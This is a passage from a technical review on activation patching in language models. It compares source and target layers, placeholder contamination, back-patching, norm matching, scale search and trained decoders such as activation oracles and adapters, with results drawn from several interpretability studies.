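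Patching into the middle of a prompt is also difficult because the imported information has to travel from the placeholder to the end of the prompt, and only the attention modules above the target layer can carry it there. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) isolates this problem by prompting models for the capital of Italy while replacing the hidden states of "Italy" at one layer with those of "France" from the same layer of another prompt. The norms match, and both words name countries. Every model tested had a clear transition layer. The model answered "Paris" if the swap came before that layer and "Rome" if it came later.

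A patch at a late layer in the middle of a prompt can fail completely, even when the state is intact and suits its layer, because the information used from the original word has already reached the end of the prompt.

Insertion at layer 0 avoids contamination because the vector replaces the placeholder's embedding before the first layer runs, so every layer computes its keys and values from the imported vector. The explainer by Hussein and colleagues instead uses 0 for the output of the first layer. A patch there leaves the first layer's keys and values computed from the placeholder. Models that add a position vector to the embedding, such as GPT-2, need an extra step at layer 0, because replacing the sum also removes the position. Most current models encode position inside the attention modules and don't have this problem.

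Changing the placeholder token may help less than changing the target layer. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026), which patches a vector into a prompt in place of a longer text, found little difference between placeholders as long as they were neutral and always tokenized the same way. Accuracy fell when the patch went in further from the placeholder. The experiment did not measure contamination itself, so a letter with a strong meaning, like the "x" of algebra, could still be a worse choice than these results suggest. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also propose patching several layers at once as a remedy, but leave it to future work.

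### The full grid for attributes in GPT-J

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested every pair of source and target layers in GPT-J on attributes such as a country's currency. They took the source states from the last token of the subject's name in Wikipedia passages of up to 20 tokens, and patched them into relation prompts such as "The largest city in x". They used 1,453 examples across twelve tasks, all facts that GPT-J could produce when it read the subject as ordinary text.

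Success was highest when both the source and target layers were early to middle, and lower when either layer was late. The paper's heatmaps are a safer guide to relative depth than to exact layer numbers. GPT-J has 28 layers, but the description of the statistical test refers to a 40-layer model.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that late source layers decode poorly because of the shift towards next-token prediction. For late target layers, they point to contamination, since all but the first of the 20 generated tokens could attend to the old "x".

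Late targets also leave few layers above them to turn "United States" into "New York City", and the effect of this shortage can't be separated from contamination in the grid. The first generated token would help to distinguish the two, because in this prompt a shortage of layers can affect it but contamination can't. If late targets failed on that token too, contamination could not be the whole explanation.

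The source layer mattered much more for some tasks than others. Accuracy at identifying whether a substance is a solid, liquid or gas averaged 92% across source layers, with a standard deviation of only 2 points. Accuracy at identifying the colour of a fruit's inside averaged 38%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Counting an answer as correct if any target layer produces it inflates both averages, probably more for the first task, which has only three possible answers.

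The same paper has two more grids, one for repairing two-step questions and one for patching between models. In both, the best results come from target layers in the early or early-to-middle part of the network.

### Early insertion in LLaMA 2 70B

In 2024, Chen and colleagues fixed the target layer near the bottom of the model from the start, using layer 3 of the 80 layers in LLaMA-2-70B-Chat by default. The five placeholders were in the user's message, and the prompt continued with the opening of the model's reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:".

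The researchers measured accuracy with TextWorld, a program that generates text-based games. Each passage described a series of actions and the condition of several objects. They took the hidden state at the last mention of one object and asked the model to choose between a true and a false description of that object's condition. They evaluated 3,400 examples.

Accuracy ranged from 60% to 80% and increased with the source layer. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) did about as well with 100 training examples. Guessing between the two options would score about 50%, so the weakest layers were not far above chance.

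The researchers then varied the target layer and averaged over source layers. Target layers below 20 generally gave higher accuracy than later ones. This supports choosing a target layer in the first quarter of the model, but not layer 3 in particular.

Chen and colleagues suggest that information inserted too late can't reach the last token in time. The experiment with Italy and France supports this, because SelfIE's placeholders also come before the end of the prompt. Contamination could also contribute, since inserting at layer 20 leaves the original placeholders in a quarter of the model's layers, compared with three layers at the default setting.

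Other work also uses early target layers. *Unveiling LLMs* (2024) inserts a summary of a sentence's hidden states into the first layer, whichever layer the states came from. Hussein and colleagues repeated the entity-description task in a 40-layer model, always patching into the first layer, and reported that the model typically resolves entities somewhere in the first 20 layers. Same-layer scores peaked much earlier, at the fifth layer, which suggests that the target layer caused some of their decline after that point. However, the two versions of the task used different scoring methods, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

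### Why the two main studies disagree about late source layers

In both studies, early target layers worked well, but the results for source layers differed. Attributes became harder to decode from late layers in GPT-J, while the condition of an object became easier to decode from them in LLaMA 2 70B. The experiments differ in several ways, any of which could have contributed to these opposite results.

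The most plausible reason is the kind of information being decoded. GPT-J learned countries' currencies in training, so it needs little more than a country's identity to retrieve its currency, and that identity is available after a few layers. Whether a particular chest is open depends on the passage, so the model has to combine the object with events described elsewhere in the text, which may take many more layers.

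Gong and colleagues provide some support from newer models. Their source prompts assign unusual properties, as in "Here is a purple broccoli", and the aim is to recover "purple" instead of the usual green. They patch within the same layer and choose that layer by a score. The chosen layers are in the middle or later part of each model:

| Model | Chosen layer | Layers in the model |
|---|---|---|
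| Llama 2 7B | 13 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21 | 32 |
| Qwen3 4B | 24 | 36 |

This is weaker evidence than an accuracy sweep. Four-fifths of the score comes from the logit lens, which works poorly on early layers and so favours later ones. The rest measures how strongly the patched state can still influence the answer. When the researchers varied the weighting, they found only two or three candidate layers per model, so the choice doesn't depend entirely on one setting.

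Even with good layers, the decoding was not always faithful. When a model strongly preferred an item's usual colour, it gave the colour from the source prompt in only 23% to 48% of cases, depending on the model.

Token position is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because both studies use hidden states from a mention of the entity itself. It can matter a great deal in other comparisons. The late-layer successes in the next-token test come from states that were about to produce an output, whereas almost any word could follow the last token of a country's name in the middle of a passage.

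SelfIE's test offered two options, while GPT-J had to produce the attribute in free text. A hidden state that only slightly favours the true option can be enough for a correct choice between two, even if it couldn't support a full description. In Gong and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 4B recovered the colour in 48% of cases with two options and in 18% when it had to continue a list of examples. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 37% and 5%. The gap was less clear for tasks with few possible answers, such as gender and age. Answer format can therefore change overall accuracy, but these results don't show that it would reverse the trend across layers.

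LLaMA-2-70B-Chat is more than ten times as large as GPT-J and has been trained to follow instructions, so it might better decode hidden states from late layers when they are patched into early ones. The section on larger models examines the evidence. The two experiments don't separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

The target layer is a less likely explanation. SelfIE always used an early target layer, but late GPT-J states did worse than earlier ones even when patched into early layers.

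None of these studies tested both known facts and conditions set by the text in one model. A direct test would take states from the same tokens, patch them into a fixed early target layer, and ask about each kind of information in both formats. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to look in early to middle layers for known facts and in somewhat later layers for conditions set by the text.

### Sweeps on newer models

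Work from 2025 and 2026 adds several results, but no one seems to have published a full source-by-target grid for a current open model. One reason is the compute it would take. Gong and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, and they consider even a scan of the diagonal compute-intensive enough to replace with a score.

Li and colleagues came closest in 2025, when they patched states from 15 early source layers of Llama 3 into all 32 target layers. This took 2,880 sets of runs across six datasets. They counted a state as decoded if any target layer succeeded and then averaged over source layers, so their published accuracy doesn't show which pairs worked. They left out the later source layers to save computing time and to match another method, so their results can't show whether the decline seen in GPT-J also occurs in Llama 3.

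Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, varied the source layer and token but always inserted the state at layer 0. They used 500 questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could answer immediately but that required an unstated intermediate step. For example, the model completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens" without mentioning Plato. They patched the state from every layer and token, and checked ten generated descriptions of each state for the unstated name.

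Without training, the name appeared at least once for 56% of the questions, but the signal was weak and mostly confined to a single token position. With a trained adapter, the name appeared for 91% of the questions, and over a wider range of layers and tokens. At the adapter's best single layer, it appeared for 73%.

The gap between 73% and 91% shows how much a search over layers can add. But even on questions where both methods succeeded, only 4.3% of descriptions with the adapter contained the name, compared with 0.4% without it. Someone who tried only one layer, at the wrong token, would probably conclude that the model didn't represent Plato.

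The adapter also changes which source layers are usable. For Qwen 2.5 models, Pepper and colleagues trained one adapter on vectors from the middle half of the layers, such as layers 7 to 20 of 28. It decoded vectors from any of these layers without the layer number as an input. Without training, the same method found the right topic among its top 100 candidates less than 2% of the time at every model size. These vectors were differences between activations, so the figure may not apply to ordinary hidden states, but it shows that inserting a vector cleanly at layer 0 doesn't guarantee a readable result.

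The scale of the vector can also shift the apparent boundaries. *Superscopes* (2025) amplifies hidden states before patching them. In one example, this made an entity readable two layers earlier than plain patching did. The evidence comes from a variety of short prompts, with any such improvement counted as a success. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about statements such as "the model resolves the name at layer 5", because a failed decoding at layer 4 may only mean that the vector was too weak for where it was inserted.

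### Where to start

The best pair of layers to try first depends on what the decoding is meant to reveal. The depths below are fractions of the model's total number of layers, because no study has shown that exact layer numbers carry over from one model to another.

| Aim | Source layer | Target layer | Placeholder | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next token the model will predict | From about a third of the depth upwards | Same as source | At the end; read one token | Four models tested by Ghandeharioun and colleagues |
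| A known attribute of an entity | Early to middle, at the last token of the name | Early to middle | At the end | Full grid for GPT-J |
| An open description of an entity | Each layer in the first half | Layer 0 to 3 | As late as possible | Contamination in Vicuna; first-layer patching by Hussein and colleagues |
| A condition or property set by the text | Middle to late | First quarter | Before a question with two options | TextWorld results for LLaMA 2 70B; layers chosen by Gong and colleagues |
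| An unstated intermediate step | All layers, at several tokens | Layer 0, with a trained adapter | In a request for an explanation | Llama 3.1 8B results by Pepper and colleagues |

The first rule has the broadest support and the least risk, since same-layer patching preserves the norm and a single generated token can't be contaminated. The evidence for the attribute rule comes from one model from 2021. For properties set by the text, the two sources agree on later source layers but not on the target layer. Gong and colleagues patched into the same layer, and only SelfIE recommends inserting early.

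A coarse search can replace the full grid. Pairing six source layers spread over the model with target layers at 0, at 3, at a quarter of the depth and at the source layer itself gives at most 24 pairs to test, compared with 1,024 for the full grid in a 32-layer model. The search requires examples with known answers, plus a separate set to measure the accuracy of the best pair. If the early targets produce fluent text about the wrong subject, the next step is to check the norm. If the descriptions are about variables, letters or placeholders, the target layer is too high.

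## Why late states can be read from early layers

In the layer sweeps, early target layers often worked best, even for states from much later in the model. This is surprising because the layer that receives such a state never had an input like it in training. When SelfIE inserts a state from layer 60 of LLaMA 2 70B at layer 3, layer 4 processes a vector that has already been through 60 layers. The usual explanation is that all layers share one coordinate system, so a direction in the residual stream means much the same thing at every depth. The evidence supports this better for the middle layers than for the first and last few.

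### The argument for shared coordinates

All modules add to the same residual stream, and the model applies a single unembedding matrix to the final sum. Every module's output, whether from layer 2 or layer 30, therefore affects the token scores through the same matrix. Chen and colleagues, who based SelfIE on this idea, hypothesise that it leads to a unified representation across layers, which would let the model faithfully interpret a state inserted at a different layer.

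A simpler reason may be that the hidden state is a sum. A state from layer 40 still contains what the first three layers added, unless a later module has removed it, so part of the state is already in a form that layer 4 can use. That part may be small. Given the norm growth in GPT-2 XL, the early contribution would be only about a fifth as long as the whole vector.

Neither reason shows that all layers use the same directions for the same features. Vectors can be added if they have the same number of entries. One module could write a feature in a direction that only the next ten layers use, and a later module could erase it before the unembedding.

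An observation in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothesis some support. They trained models to describe vectors inserted at the embedding layer, which is part of the residual stream. This worked for vectors from the residual stream, but in early experiments the models struggled with vectors from other components. Li, Guo and colleagues suspect that a vector has to enter the same type of location it came from.

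### Two objections

One objection is that late states shift towards predicting the next token. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute this shift to what training rewards. They cite an earlier finding that a linear method for extracting attributes stayed accurate in late layers only when the attribute was also the next token.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, place the start of this shift about halfway through the model. They applied the logit lens after every layer of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models and found little progress towards the final prediction in the first half. In the second half, neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens became more common, but near the end, neurons that lower it outnumbered them. Lad and colleagues hypothesise that the last layers remove features the model no longer needs for its prediction. If so, a very late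 state lacks some information, and no choice of target layer can recover it.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Hopping Too Late*. They studied two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must identify John Lennon before it can name Yoko Ono. They patched states from the last token of the inner phrase ("Imagine") into a prompt that asks for a description of an entity. In LLaMA 2 13B, the intermediate name appeared when the state came from an early layer. When the state came from a late layer, the name appeared almost exclusively if they patched it in after the final layer, which is roughly what the logit lens does. The lower layers couldn't turn these late states into the name, although the unembedding could. If the coordinates were the same throughout the model, patching into early layers should have worked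 too.

The other objection is that training fits each layer's weights to the states that the layer below produces, so layer 4 is never trained to handle a state from layer 60. Researchers have tested how much this matters by changing the order in which layers run.

### Skipping, swapping and reversing layers

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, but deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* similarly reports that only the first layer was crucial and that removing any other barely affected the model's predictions.

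These changes are small compared with moving a state from layer 30 to layer 3. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made larger changes in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They kept the first and last layers of Llama 2 7B in place and rearranged a block of middle layers, again without retraining.

| Change to the middle block | Effect on benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Skip the whole block | Gradual decline as the block grows |
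| Run it in reverse order | Gradual decline, smaller than with skipping |
| Run it in random order | Smaller decline than in reverse order |
| Run all its layers on the same input and average the outputs | Smaller decline than with skipping, but larger than in reverse order |
| Replace every layer in it with a copy of the centre layer | Rapid fall to the level of guessing |

Reversing the layer order is the closest to patching a late state into an earlier layer. If layers 10 to 22 run backwards, layer 10 receives a state that layers 22 to 11 have already processed. Scores were higher with the reversed layers than without them, so the layers could still do something useful with their input. If they had added only noise, skipping them should have worked at least as well. The failure of the copied centre layer suggests that middle layers share a representation but perform different operations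 on it.

The changes reduced performance most on reasoning tasks, especially mathematical word problems. The order of processing therefore still matters, even with a shared representation.

The first and last few layers differ from the middle ones. Sun, Pickett and colleagues compared the directions of hidden states across the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B and found four or five groups: the first layer, the next three, a large middle group, and the last one or two layers. Deeper models seem to have more distinct layers at the start. On that basis, both SelfIE's layer 3 of 80 and the second layer that Karvonen and colleagues use would fall outside the middle group, where the case for shared coordinates is strongest.

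Inserting a late state at an early layer may still work. When a model skips its first layer, every later layer has to work without that layer's output at every token position, which is why Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. A patched late state has already been through the first layer in the source prompt, and it replaces the state at only one or a few positions. The early layers have to process something unfamiliar, but every layer still has the inputs it depends on.

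A late state's large norm may also help explain why early insertion works. Updates barely change the direction of a vector that is too long, so an unscaled late state could pass through the first layers almost unchanged and reach the middle layers, which handle such states more easily. This is an inference from the arithmetic of pre-norm blocks and applies only without rescaling.

### Answering a two-step question with a patched state

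Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether a model can use a patched state for a further step of reasoning. They used two-step questions such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". Models sometimes fail on such questions even when they can identify Microsoft as the language's creator and name Microsoft's CEO. The researchers generated 1,104 questions and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B could complete each step separately.

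They split each question into an inner part, such as "the company that created Visual Basic Script", and an outer part, such as "The current CEO of". They then replaced the hidden state at the outer part's last token with the one from the inner part's last token. Neither part could attend to the other, so the patched state had to supply the company's identity.

The model answered 23 of the 46 questions correctly (50%) with patching and 9 (19.57%) with ordinary generation. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised accuracy to 35.71%, according to the paper, but no whole number of correct answers out of 46 gives that percentage. A score of 15 out of 42 would, so the researchers may have tested this baseline on fewer questions.

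The comparison is biased towards patching because a question counted as correct if any pair of source and target layers produced the answer within 20 tokens, while each baseline had one attempt. A 40-layer model has 1,600 such pairs. The researchers also used their knowledge of how each question was built to decide where to patch, and they present the result as a proof of concept, not as a rival to step-by-step prompting. The sample is also small and uneven, with 33 of the 46 questions containing an inner part that asks which country a food comes from. Even if all 46 were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way.

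States from most source layers worked best when patched into target layers 6 to 16. Patching also succeeded more often on average when the target layer was at or below the source layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that a later target layer is too late because the model has already processed "The current CEO of" and can't apply it to a new subject. The lower end of the range fits the finding that the first few layers are different.

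The success of late source layers seems to conflict with the results of Biran and colleagues, whose late states from the same kind of token were almost unreadable below the final layer. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because Biran and colleagues required the model to name the intermediate entity, whereas Ghandeharioun and colleagues needed only the answer that follows from it. A state might let the model retrieve Microsoft's CEO without leading it to write "Microsoft". The source text also differed, because Biran and colleagues took their states from the complete question, including its outer part. The studies used different models too, so the cause remains uncertain.

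### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues also moved late states into earlier layers of the same prompt, a method they call back-patching. They ran the model on a two-step question and stored one token's state after a late layer. They then ran the same question again, replaced the same token's state after an earlier layer with the stored one, and let the model generate its answer as usual.

They applied this to questions that the model got wrong even though it could answer both steps separately. They had first removed questions that the model could answer without the inner subject or the inner relation, because it might be answering those through a shortcut. The table shows how many wrong answers at least one back-patch corrected. The last column gives the number of layer pairs in which the target is below the source, which is $L(L-1)/2$ for a model with $L$ layers.

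| Model | Wrong answers tested | Corrected by a patch at the end of the inner phrase | Corrected by a patch at the end of the question | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% | 496 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% | 780 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% | 496 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% | 3,160 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% | 496 |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% | 630 |

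These success rates are upper limits on what a user could achieve, because the researchers needed to know the right answer to recognise a successful pair. Hundreds of attempts also give the model many chances to produce the answer by accident, and the rates don't correct for this. Biran and colleagues report that back-patching preserved all the originally correct answers, but under the same rule, an answer counted as preserved if at least one pair left it correct. They say the method isn't practical for answering questions unless someone finds a way to choose the layers in advance.

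At the end of the question, back-patching in LLaMA 2 13B worked best with upper source layers and lower target layers. This is direct evidence that lower layers can use late states, at least at the position where the model is about to answer. At the end of the inner phrase, lower source layers worked better, which agrees with the finding that late states from that token are hard to read.

### What the repeated layers add

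Suppose a model has 32 layers and the user moves a state from layer 25 to layer 5. The state has already been through 25 layers and now goes through another 27, for a total of 52, so it goes through layers 6 to 25 twice.

Patching a late state into an earlier layer gives the model more steps and lets it use facts that only the lower layers can retrieve. Biran and colleagues found that models usually identify the intermediate entity in early layers and the final answer in later ones. If the model identifies John Lennon too late, the layers that could have retrieved his spouse may already have run. Putting the state back below those layers means they can process it after Lennon has been identified.

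The timing data offer modest support for this account. In four of the six models, the name of the intermediate entity became readable at a later layer on wrongly answered questions than on correctly answered ones. The average delay was 3 layers in LLaMA 3 8B but only 0.2 in LLaMA 2 7B. In the other two models, LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the name became readable slightly earlier on wrongly answered questions.

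Back-patching therefore shows that a late state contains information the lower layers can use, but we can't infer from the new answer what the state contained. The original run ended in a wrong answer, and the repeated layers may have retrieved "Yoko Ono" for the first time, so we can't assume that the late state already contained that name.

The information in the answer may not have come through the patched vector. The second run contains the whole question, so the repeated layers can attend to its earlier tokens again. A separate inspection prompt prevents this by leaving out the question, but the model can still add information from its weights, and an early target layer gives it more layers to do so.

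### Training a model to read late states

Fine-tuning addresses the objection about unfamiliar inputs by training the early layers on late states. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this approach in 2024 as LatentQA. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, a model learns to use the hidden states of a conversation to answer questions about the chatbot's hidden instructions, such as what tone it should use. The states replace those of placeholder tokens after the first layer, the position that Pan and colleagues found best.

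| Decoder | Vectors read | Where they enter | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan, Chen and Steinhardt | States from whole stretches of a conversation | After the first layer | Questions about system prompts |
| Karvonen and colleagues, open models | States from 25%, 50% and 75% of the depth | After the second layer | About 1 million mixed examples |
| Karvonen and colleagues, Claude Haiku 3.5 | States from one middle layer | At the first layer | A similar mixture, in a different format |
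| Li, Guo and colleagues | SAE features from every layer | At the embedding layer | Existing descriptions of the features |

Karvonen and colleagues call their trained models activation oracles. They trained the open models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns small updates to them. In about 600,000 of the training examples, the model has to predict the words before or after the point where the states came from. The rest are yes-or-no questions about a text and questions from the LatentQA dataset. Training took 10 hours on one H100 processor for Qwen3 8B, and 90 processor-hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. The training used states from three depths, but the main evaluations used only states from the middle of the model.

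Karvonen and colleagues compared inserting a vector after the first layer with inserting it after the second. In Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the choice made no significant difference to the training loss. In Llama 3.3 70B, inserting after the second layer gave a loss about 10% lower, and inserting after the first reduced performance by 1% to 11% across three tests. They had expected the second layer to work better because LoRA might more easily integrate a vector inserted further from the embedding. They didn't test layers in the middle of the model, so the comparison doesn't show that early insertion is best for a trained decoder.

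Li, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to describe its own SAE features and compared it with the original model. They report that the first few layers worked about equally well for the original model, and they chose the embedding layer for all their experiments. The original model had five attempts at describing each vector, with the vector multiplied by factors from 1 to 50, and only its best description counted.

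| Inserted vector | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | Similarity to the reference description | 40.1 | 76.2 |
| Ordinary hidden state | Prediction of where the vector is active | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| Difference between two hidden states | Prediction of where the vector is active | 21.0 | 32.0 |

Another language model assigns the similarity score. For the prediction score, a model uses the description to predict how strongly the vector matches each token of a text, and the score is the correlation with the true values, multiplied by 100. The two measures aren't comparable, but the trained and untrained models can be compared within each row. The training data contained no ordinary hidden states, and training improved the score for them by only 6.4 points. This suggests that untrained early layers can already use a real hidden state to a considerable extent, provided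 that its scale is right. The scores are averages, so they don't show whether states from layer 30 did as well as those from layer 10.

The model also needed relatively little training to describe SAE features. It reached 71% of its final similarity score with 1,024 examples per layer, 0.8% of the full set. Training a different model, Qwen3 8B, to describe Llama's vectors worked less well. With a learned linear map for each source layer, Qwen scored 70.3 on SAE features but only 21.1 on ordinary hidden states. If Llama's early layers had to learn to read late states from scratch, Llama should have had a much smaller advantage over Qwen. This fits the idea that a model's layers share much of their coordinate system, although fine-tuning may also have taught the early layers some translation.

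A trained decoder can still be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people, then asked their oracles for facts such as a person's favourite food, given only hidden states from a sentence containing the name. Accuracy for open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. The oracles often guess and were not trained to express doubt.

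*Building Better Activation Oracles* gives the oracle states from several layers, so the user doesn't have to rely on a single source layer. It warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from a state and answer from that text, which makes good scores hard to interpret. The paper criticises both the LatentQA dataset and the task of predicting nearby words, and expects the largest future gains to come from a better unsupervised training task.

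## Correcting a misplaced state: norm matching, scale search and learned maps

Remedies for a misplaced state range from multiplying it by a single number to applying a learned matrix with millions of entries. Scaling corrects only the vector's length, so correcting its direction requires a learned map. That map needs training data and can make the decoding worse if the data doesn't suit the vectors.

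### Norm matching

When the vector replaces the placeholder's state, the rule for norm matching is

$$f(v)=\alpha\,r_{\ell^*}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $v$ is the vector, $r_{\ell^*}$ is the native norm of the target layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength relative to that norm. Plain norm matching uses $\alpha=1$. This would shrink a GPT-2 XL state from layer 40 to about a fifth of its length before it enters layer 3.

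*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) measures the strength of the vectors it adds to a model's states in the same way. The unit is the median norm of the states across the tokens of nine sentences, so $\alpha=4$ means a vector four times that long. For an experiment without a prompt, the paper measures the norm again on text without the prompt.

Alternatively, a hidden state can be multiplied by the ratio of the two layers' native norms, $r_{\ell^*}/r_\ell$. This preserves differences in norm between tokens, but those are usually small. Kazei measured a norm of 1,640 ± 220 after the last layer of Qwen3 1.7B, so the two rules would typically differ by about 13% there. The first rule is safer because the second would leave an attention sink's norm far too large.

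Absolute scales don't carry over between models. Scales of 30 to 50 often work well for SAE vectors in Gemma 2B, but a vector of length 50 would be only 3% as long as the states Kazei measured. It is therefore better to record an injection scale as a multiple of the native norm.

When the vector is added to the placeholder's state $h_p$, norm matching uses the length of that state:

$$h'=h_p+\alpha\,\lVert h_p\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

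Karvonen and colleagues use norm-matched addition in their open models, which keeps the placeholder's own state in the sum. If the two vectors are at right angles and $\alpha=1$, each contributes half of the squared length, and the sum is about 1.4 times as long as the original state. With $\alpha=2$, the placeholder's share falls to a fifth, but the sum is about 2.2 times as long as the original. Rescaling the sum to $\lVert h_p\rVert$ corrects its length without changing its direction. A decoder can learn to ignore the placeholder only through fine-tuning, so replacement is usually the better choice for a model that hasn't been fine-tuned.

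A state can have the right norm and still disrupt the layers above it. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares two ways of steering a model's output that leave the norm unchanged. One adds a vector and rescales the result, which turns some tokens' states more than others. The other turns every state by the same angle. At high strengths, the fixed-angle method damaged the model's text much more, as measured by perplexity. This evidence comes from steering rather than decoding.

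### Searching for the right scale

Even after norm matching, the best scale can vary from vector to vector. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (*Self-explaining SAE features*, 2024) studied this by inserting SAE decoder vectors into Gemma 2B. They asked the model for the meaning of the word "X" and began its answer with 'The meaning of the word "X" is'. At layer 2, they replaced the states of the "X" tokens with a decoder vector multiplied by a chosen scale.

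The model gave contradictory explanations at low scales and, at high scales, explanations vague enough to fit almost anything, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The researchers suggest that the signal at low scales is too weak for the model to detect. This is consistent with pre-norm blocks, where updates from later layers soon outweigh a short vector but barely change the direction of a long one.

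The explanations are fluent at every scale, so a bad one is hard to recognise. In an example from Pepper and colleagues, an SAE feature responds to code that handles events. The untrained method described a small hill at scale 1, a device that detects events at scale 2, and a formal meeting at scale 3. When the researchers tested these descriptions by having the model write short texts matching each one, 0%, 17% and 3% of the texts, respectively, activated the feature. They chose this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

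Kharlapenko and colleagues developed two measures for choosing a scale without a reference label. The first, self-similarity, is the cosine similarity between the SAE vector $v$ and the layer-16 state at the last prompt token:

$$\mathrm{sim}(s)=\cos\big(h^{16}_{\text{last}}(s),\,v\big)$$

Here $s$ is the injection scale. The model starts its answer from the last prompt token, so information about the vector should be present there. However, self-similarity keeps rising after the explanations have become generic, so the scale that maximizes it would be too high.

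The second measure is the entropy of the first answer token:

$$H(s)=-\sum_t p_s(t)\log p_s(t)$$

where $p_s(t)$ is the probability that the answer begins with token $t$. A low value means that the model strongly favours a few tokens. Entropy often has a local minimum between scales 30 and 50, which frequently coincides with the best explanation. Its lowest value overall is usually at a smaller scale, sometimes at zero, where the prompt contains no information about the feature.

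The two measures err in opposite directions, so the researchers normalised both and took a weighted difference, which can be written as

$$C(s)=\widetilde{\mathrm{sim}}(s)-\lambda\,\widetilde{H}(s)$$

The tildes mark normalised values, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the researchers did not tune extensively. Both measures are available before the model generates any text, so a user can score dozens of scales with one pass over the prompt per scale, then generate explanations only for the best few.

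### How well scale selection works

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the method on half of the features in a layer-6 SAE for Gemma 2B. They generated explanations at 32 scales between 0 and 200 and discarded those with low peak self-similarity. They then used Llama 70B to judge whether the explanations agreed with existing labels on Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. Agreement was about 51% with all 32 explanations and about 54% with the three that scored best on the combined measure.

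The three-point gain may have arisen because the judge found a short list easier to assess. If a feature counted as correct whenever any explanation matched, three explanations could never score higher than the full set that includes them. Still, the result suggests that the combined measure discards few good explanations.

The reference labels were also weak, because GPT-3.5 had written them from only a few examples of text that activated each feature. The researchers therefore checked 100 features where the judge had reported a disagreement. They used a lenient standard, which accepted a description of the broader meaning, and a stricter one.

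| Verdict on the 100 disputed features | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's own explanation was right | 33 | 20 |
| Only the reference label was right | 9 | 21 |
| Both were right | 30 | 29 |
| Both were right, but the right explanation was outside the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both were wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The feature was hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Both explanations were right for 35 to 39 of these features, depending on the standard. If the sample is representative, the true agreement with all 32 explanations was closer to 70% than 51%. However, the researchers were judging their own method, and the two columns show how much the result depends on what counts as a correct explanation.

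A low peak in self-similarity can be a sign that no scale will work. The researchers suggest that values above about 0.01 generally indicate success, but they found failures above that value and successes below it, and the threshold varies by layer. A threshold of 0.01 is also very low, since two random directions in a model with 2,048-dimensional vectors, such as Gemma 2B, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. A threshold from one set-up should be tested before it is used in another.

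Some failures come from the prompt instead of the scale. For a feature active on words beginning with "Char", the model described a gift, apparently from "charity", or something charming. A prompt that asked the model to repeat "X" four times recovered the token itself more often. A reader commented on the post that explanations at high scales drifted towards letters of the alphabet, which looks like contamination from the "X". Shortening the prompt and replacing "X" with the tokenizer's marker for unknown text gave more consistent results, but the reader tested only a few features.

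Users who can score descriptions automatically don't need these indirect measures. Pepper and colleagues used a grid of twelve scales from 0.1 to 23.3, each about 1.6 times the one before. On a small subset of vectors, they found the best run of six consecutive scales for each method and dataset. They then generated six descriptions per vector, chose the one with the highest score, and scored it again with a new random seed. The highest of six noisy scores tends to be too high, so without the second score, even six copies of the same label would appear better than one.

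### Learning the correction

A scale search has to start again for every new vector. An adapter learns one correction from many vectors whose meanings are already known. Pepper and colleagues compared several kinds:

| Adapter | Formula |
|---|---|
| Identity | $f(h)=h$ |
| Scale only | $f(h)=\alpha h$ |
| Scale and bias | $f(h)=\alpha h+b$ |
| Scale, bias and low-rank map | $f(h)=\alpha h+UV^\top h+b$ |
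| Full-rank map | $f(h)=Wh+b$ |

The bias $b$ is a learned vector that the adapter adds to every input. The matrices $U$ and $V$ each have $r$ columns, so the low-rank map can adjust only $r$ directions, whereas $W$ can change every direction independently.

The training data consists of vectors with text labels. Pepper and colleagues first scale each vector to length 1, apply the adapter, and insert the result at layer 0 of a prompt that asks for the placeholder's meaning. They then adjust the adapter to raise the probability of the correct label. For a label with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the loss is

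$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p\big(y_t\mid \text{prompt},\,f(h),\,y_{<t}\big)$$

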